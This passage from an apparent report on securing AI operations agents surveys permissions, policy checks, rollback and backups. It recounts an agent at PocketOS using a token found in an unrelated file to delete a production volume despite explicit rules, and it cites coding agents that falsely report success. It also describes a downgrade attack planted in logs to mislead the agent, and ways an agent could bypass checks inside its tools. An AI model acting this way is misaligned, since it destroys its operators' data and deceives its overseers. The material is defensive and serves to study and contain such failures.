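Government frameworks often leave the choice between these arrangements to the operator. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) note in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, set out principles but not specific technical measures. Their own framework, which comes partly from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is closer to approval by severity. An organisation lists what an agent can do, such as run code or change system settings, and applies stricter controls to riskier capabilities. It must adopt the most basic controls in every case, and Khoo and colleagues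 expect considerable risk to remain even with several controls in place.

Some products already let reviewers do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda rather than official guidance, describes two kinds of review in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. The agent can ask a person to confirm an action, or it can hand control back to that person, who can then change the details or add information before anything runs. At the web shop, an engineer could use the second kind to replace the downgrade with a test order.

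Approval by severity works only if the company classifies actions correctly, and an attacker can aim for a class that nobody reviews. The planted downgrade from 7.4 to 7.3 looks like an ordinary rollback that engineers can reverse in minutes, so a simple scheme would let the agent run it without approval. But returning to 7.4 would not undo a theft of customer records that happened while 7.3 was running. The company should therefore classify each action by the worst that could happen before anyone reverses it, and have a person review any change that weakens security, even if the change is easy to reverse.

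## Technical limits on what an agent can do

Sorting actions by severity protects a company only if the agent cannot run a severe action without approval. The company can tell the agent to wait for approval, or it can withhold the permission so that the action fails until somebody grants it. *Least Privilege for AI Agents*, a guide from the training company KodeKloud, illustrates the difference with the rule "never delete production data". The rule is only a preference if it is in the agent's prompt, but removing the delete permission from the agent's role creates a control.

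Instructions fail whenever the model ignores, misreads or loses them. At PocketOS, explicit safety rules did not prevent the deletion. Many companies seem to rely on instructions alone. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching technical control.

Several technical limits can apply to an action before it reaches production. The agent needs a credential, access to the right environment and a tool that performs the action. Other software can then test the request without carrying it out, check it against written rules and apply it to a small part of the system first. If the result is bad, software can reverse the change or engineers can restore a backup.

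### Credentials for one task and a short time

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. The web shop's agent can diagnose failed orders with read access to telemetry and release records. To roll back version 42, it also needs permission to change the checkout service, but not the payment service or the orders database. The cloud provider enforces these permissions regardless of the agent's reasoning, so they limit the damage from hallucination and manipulation even when nobody can explain the agent's choice.

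Least privilege does not stop an agent from taking a wrong action that its permissions allow. An agent that blames version 42 needs the same permission whether it is right or wrong. In the attack on the payment page, permission to roll back the payment software would have been enough to carry out the harmful downgrade.

A short lifetime limits how long a credential can be misused. If a token expires after an hour, a copy forgotten in a file is useless the next day. Expiry also matters when an administrator cancels a token early, because a service that checks permissions offline may not learn of the cancellation. *ZeroGate* (2026) points out that such a service may then accept the token until it expires or the next update arrives. But a program can delete a database in nine seconds, so even a one-hour token leaves enough time for serious damage.

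Even with single-use tokens, one approval can lead to several executions, because an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash may receive a fresh token for the same approval. Shah and Kathrotia cite work that prevents this by having the token issuer keep a permanent count of how often the agent has used each approval.

A valid credential also doesn't show whether an attacker has influenced the agent since it received the credential. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) similarly points out that when agents delegate work to each other, a security incident at one can make another's valid credential unsafe to use. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes checking every action against the agent's identity, its task and the sensitive resources it has already accessed. Under this proposal, accessing those resources can only reduce the agent's remaining permissions. For example, an agent that had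 read visitors' text could lose the right to change the payment software but keep the right to restart it.

### Separate access to staging and production

Many coding agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps their commands from affecting the rest of the machine. *Nexus* (2026) distinguishes this isolation from authorization, which determines the environments and operations a caller can use. An agent in a well-isolated sandbox can still delete a production database over the network if the sandbox contains a production token and allows outside connections.

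Separate accounts and credentials for staging and production prevent a staging agent from reaching production. If the agent uses a production identifier by mistake, it receives an error, which makes separation one of the best defences against a mistaken target. Separation also protects production from text that an attacker plants in a staging ticket. It does not help when the agent's task is in production, and it can fail where the two environments share something, such as a cache or a storage volume.

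### Choosing from a closed list

An agent in production doesn't need to write its own commands. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos et al., 2026) describes an agent for security operations, where analysts investigate signs of an attack and contain the damage. Such an agent constantly reads text that attackers wrote.

The model chooses an "intent" from a closed list of six: block a network address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account or run a script from a prepared template. It also supplies the argument, which is the detail the action needs, such as the address to block. Ordinary software does the rest:

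1. It checks that the intent is on the list.
2. It checks that the argument has the right form, for example that a network address looks like one.
3. It inserts the argument into a command template for the machine's operating system.
4. It checks that the finished command uses a permitted program and contains no characters that could smuggle in a second command.
5. A small program on the affected machine runs the command.

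This process blocks commands that the model invents and commands that an attacker writes in a log. It also makes the record of the agent's actions easier to read, because each entry names an action and a target. But an attacker can still influence which action and target the model chooses. For example, a request to block the address of the web shop's payment provider would pass every check, and customers could no longer pay.

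Koutidis and colleagues also filter text before it reaches the model. The filter uses NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, to have a language model judge whether a log entry describes an attack or contains an attacker's instructions. They tested it on 200 hostile entries and 1,000 harmless ones. Without the filter, the same model recognised 25.0% of the hostile entries. The filter caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless entry (0.1%).

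An operations agent would probably get less protection than this. Koutidis and colleagues built the test set themselves, although they did not tune the filter to it. They took most of the hostile text from three published collections of harmful chatbot requests, put it in realistic log formats and disguised some of it, for example by encoding it. The test therefore measures how well the filter spots chatbot attacks in a log. It does not cover false diagnoses like those in the study by Pasquini and colleagues, which other detectors mostly missed.

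Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one log entry in 10,000 contains an injection, the filter would usually catch it but would also block about ten harmless entries, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. The filter also raised the median time for a request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. When a smaller model decided which requests needed the full filter, detection fell to 58.0%.

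In a live test, the researchers simulated three attacks on a working installation. The 54 alerts led to 41 proposed actions:

| Simulated attack | Alerts | What the agent proposed | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated password guessing | 26 | 36 requests to block the attacker's address | Yes |
| Malicious remote commands | 14 | One request to stop a process | Right action, but the target came from the wrong field |
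| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | Four requests to block the attacker's address | No, it never proposed disabling the account |

The argument check would have rejected the request to stop a process because the target was not a valid process number, but it would have accepted the number of the wrong process. For the misused account, the closed list limited the agent to a fairly harmless action, but the attacker could have logged in again from another address. Every action required manual approval and the system dispatched none, so the test provides little evidence of how it would perform on its own.

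*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of three frameworks for building agents. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in individual calls by default. Companies that want those checks may have to add them.

### Rehearsals and rules outside the model

A dry run reports what a command would do without changing anything. It catches invalid commands and can reveal that a change is larger than intended. Kubernetes offers dry runs for many commands. The program around the model should request the dry run, because a model can invent a dry-run setting that the API ignores.

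But a dry run can't show how a change will affect customers' orders. A dry run of the rollback to version 41 would confirm that the release and the target exist, but it would not reveal that version 41 needs a database column that engineers have renamed. The attacker's downgrade would also pass, since that command is valid too.

A policy check is a separate program that compares each request with written rules and allows or denies it. Because the rules run outside the model, an attacker's text that misleads the model cannot change them. Kubernetes can run a policy check on requests to change a cluster, which is called admission control. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design with a kill switch and a further check on every tool call. This check holds some calls for approval and enforces budgets and rate limits.

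These rules check the requested change, but the agent's reason for requesting it may still be wrong. An admission check can determine whether a change satisfies the cluster's policy, but *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) points out that it does not normally establish whether there is enough evidence for the change. A rule could block version 7.3 of the payment software if someone had listed its security hole, but no such rule could detect that the agent had blamed version 42 for a problem caused by an expired certificate.

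A policy check can also fail because its data are out of date. In an experiment in *CAGE* (2026), an old record listed a program on a test cluster under lax limits, although strict ones applied. Four language models all submitted a change that was acceptable under the lax limits but unsafe under the strict ones. The cluster's own policy check would have admitted the change, but an extra check that also tested it against neighbouring sets of limits blocked it.

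Sakhinana and Runkana of Tata's research centre combined several of these limits in a "zero-trust harness", a program around the model that checks every request instead of trusting the agent because of its location or earlier behaviour. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Agentic Cloud Engineering* that each agent has its own identity and tools, a policy program checks its calls, and its deployments run in a sandbox with restricted network access.

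The agent also can't declare its own work finished. The harness moves a task forward only after software has verified the code, then the deployment, then the running service. If a check fails, the agent can try again, up to a limit of 20 attempts, 500 tool calls and two hours. These checks address the false reports of success that Al Hasan and Biswas found among coding agents.

The study tested four models on 140 cloud tasks under six failure conditions each. The harness blocked every unauthorized tool call and allowed 139 of 140 authorized ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 95.0% of the tasks, but only 12.9% when it could not retry after a failure. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, completed 56.4%, and the harness enforced its limits on that model just as reliably. This supports Vaughan's argument that such limits do not depend on the model's ability. But a perfect blocking rate shows only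 that the harness applied its rules as written, and a wrong rollback that the rules permit would count as authorized.

### Trying a change on a few users first

Operators can limit the harm from a mistaken but authorized change by using a canary rollout, which applies the change to a small share of traffic first. Bilal and colleagues' example of a well-controlled agent includes this step, along with triggers that reverse the change if problems appear.

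Suppose the web shop sends 5% of its 1,000 orders an hour to version 41 for ten minutes. If the renamed column makes all of these orders fail, the shop loses about eight orders, compared with about 167 if it had switched all its traffic at once. But a sample this small can miss a milder fault. If version 41 failed on 8% of orders, there would be a 51% chance (0.92^8) that all eight orders succeeded.

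A canary rollout works well against a false belief about what a repair will do, but poorly against the attacker's downgrade, because version 7.3 processes payments normally until somebody exploits its security hole. It also can't be used for actions that can't be done partially, such as deleting a volume.

### Reversing a repair that leaves the service worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, made undo the main safety rule of an operations agent. Their system consists of four cooperating agents. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read, the mitigation agent makes changes, and the undo agent reverses them. The system measures the severity of a failure as

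severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights are positive numbers and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Each repair then follows three steps:

1. The system records its current state and severity.
2. The mitigation agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. The system measures severity again. If severity has not risen, the changes stay. If it has risen, the undo agent reverses them in the opposite order.

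In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the change stays. In another, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

Under this rule, a completed repair never leaves an incident more severe than when it began, because every repair either ends no worse than it started or returns the system to its starting point. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. The guarantee doesn't cover the period during a repair, so if a repair makes the failure worse, customers experience the worse failure until the undo agent finishes.

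With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab and 9 of 18 in ITBench. The best competing agents on the same model solved 46.2% and 9.2%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what had made the difference in AIOpsLab:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved (of 13) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
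| Several attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

Undo therefore made the agent more effective as well as safer. Without it, each failed repair left the system harder to fix.

The ITBench result is weaker than it looks because STRATUS solved eight problems by restarting programs, which worked only because the benchmark's planted faults did not return after a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix a real misconfiguration or hardware defect. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may need fewer attempts. Evidence from live systems would be more convincing, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

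Automatic rollback also depends on how accurately the system measures severity. STRATUS keeps a repair that leaves severity unchanged, so a mistaken change that triggers no alert stays in place. At the web shop, an attacker could stop the flood of bad requests as soon as version 7.3 was running. Severity would then fall, and the system would keep the downgrade as a successful repair.

### Actions that nobody can undo

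If an agent sends customer records to an outsider, sends an email or publishes a password, no later command can make the information secret again. Undoing a database change can itself cause losses, because restoring the database to its state at 14:00 also removes every order placed since then.

STRATUS rejects actions that cannot be undone or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that a perfect undo for every change remains impractical, especially when an application has internal state or communicates with outside systems.

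A company has to stop a data leak before it happens. The design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* blocks all outgoing connections except those to approved addresses. This makes it harder for a manipulated agent to send data to an attacker, although the agent could still expose data through an approved site, such as a public issue tracker. A company can also hold outgoing actions in a queue until software has checked them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which this reduced irreversible mistakes.

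A backup protects against an agent's deletions only if the agent's credentials cannot delete the backup too. Crane describes volume backups at PocketOS that the agent's credentials could delete. Preventing this usually requires keeping backups in a separate account, preferably with a setting that blocks deletion for a fixed period. More frequent backups then reduce how much data is lost. With hourly copies protected this way, PocketOS would have lost at most about an hour of bookings.

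Independent backups work equally well against mistaken and malicious deletions. They don't prevent data theft, and each copy is another place to steal data from. They are also less useful against slow damage. If an agent corrupts a few records a day for a month, the recent backups will contain the corruption, so the company needs older copies as well. Engineers should also practise restoring backups so that they discover any faults before an outage.

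### What narrow permissions cost

A narrow list of actions can leave an agent unable to repair a fault it has diagnosed correctly. If the web shop's agent can only restart services and roll back releases, it can't renew an expired certificate. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containment, and that installing a patch or restoring a configuration would require a longer list or human approval. The problem is general, according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), because policy languages assume that whoever writes the rules knows the possible actions in advance, but an agent selects its own.

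People who favour broad permissions can argue that narrow ones remove the agent's main advantage over a script. A company bases its list of permitted actions on past incidents, but the worst outages are often new, which is why on-call engineers have wide access. Restricted agents also make customers wait, and an impatient engineer may give the agent her own credentials, which would defeat the limits. Research offers some support for broad permissions. In tests by Bi and colleagues, agents that wrote their own queries diagnosed faults better than agents with fixed procedures. STRATUS did best when it could try several repairs.

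However, most of this evidence supports letting agents freely read data or make reversible changes. The agents that Bi and colleagues tested only diagnosed faults, and STRATUS explored repairs that it could undo. An agent with broad read access can investigate a new fault and propose a repair, and an engineer can then grant temporary permission to carry it out. But a manipulated agent can leak whatever it reads, so its access should exclude data it doesn't need for diagnosis, such as customers' payment details.

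To weigh this delay against the risk of a wrong deletion, suppose the web shop has 100 incidents a year, the agent's list covers 80 of them, and an engineer takes 45 minutes to approve a repair for each of the other 20. The narrow list adds 15 hours of delay a year. If a wrong deletion causes a 30-hour loss, broad permissions are worse whenever they lead to more than one such deletion every two years. This comparison is biased toward broad permissions, since it assumes that the agent would have repaired all 20 unlisted faults correctly.

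The result changes if nobody is available at night and approval takes eight hours. The delays then total 160 hours a year, and broad permissions are better unless they cause more than five such losses a year. Even this company could allow every reversible action and prohibit deletions. Deleting production data rarely helps to end an outage, so prohibiting it does little harm. Full permissions make the most sense in a test environment that engineers can rebuild in minutes and that contains no real customer data.

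### The same limits at PocketOS

At PocketOS, the agent met a credential problem in staging, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a production volume. Each limit would have acted at a different point in this sequence:

| Limit | Where it would have acted | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Token for web domains only | Railway receives the deletion request | Yes, but Railway offered no such token |
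| Short-lived token | The agent tries to use the token it found | Yes, if the token had already expired |
| Separate staging and production access | The agent searches for a token | Yes, because it would have found no production token |
| Closed list of actions | The agent decides to delete a volume | Yes, if the agent had no other way to send a request |
| Dry run | Before the deletion | Only if it named the environment and somebody or something acted on that |
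| Policy check outside the model | Before the deletion | Yes, if every request had to pass through it |
| Gradual rollout | Nowhere | No, because a single volume cannot be deleted gradually |
| Automatic rollback | After the deletion | Only if Railway had delayed the deletion, as it now does |
| Independent backups | During recovery | No, but it would have limited the loss to data saved since the last copy |

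Several limits in the table could have failed together because a closed list, a dry run or a policy check inside the coding tool covers only requests that go through that tool. An agent that can run commands and has found a token may be able to contact Railway directly, bypassing all three and any other check added to the tool.

By contrast, Railway can enforce a token's permissions and a deletion delay on every request, however the agent sends it. The agent also cannot use the Railway token to reach a backup in another account. Operators should therefore set up these outside limits first and use checks inside the agent's own tools as a supplement. PocketOS could have started more simply by removing the production token from the machine where the agent worked.
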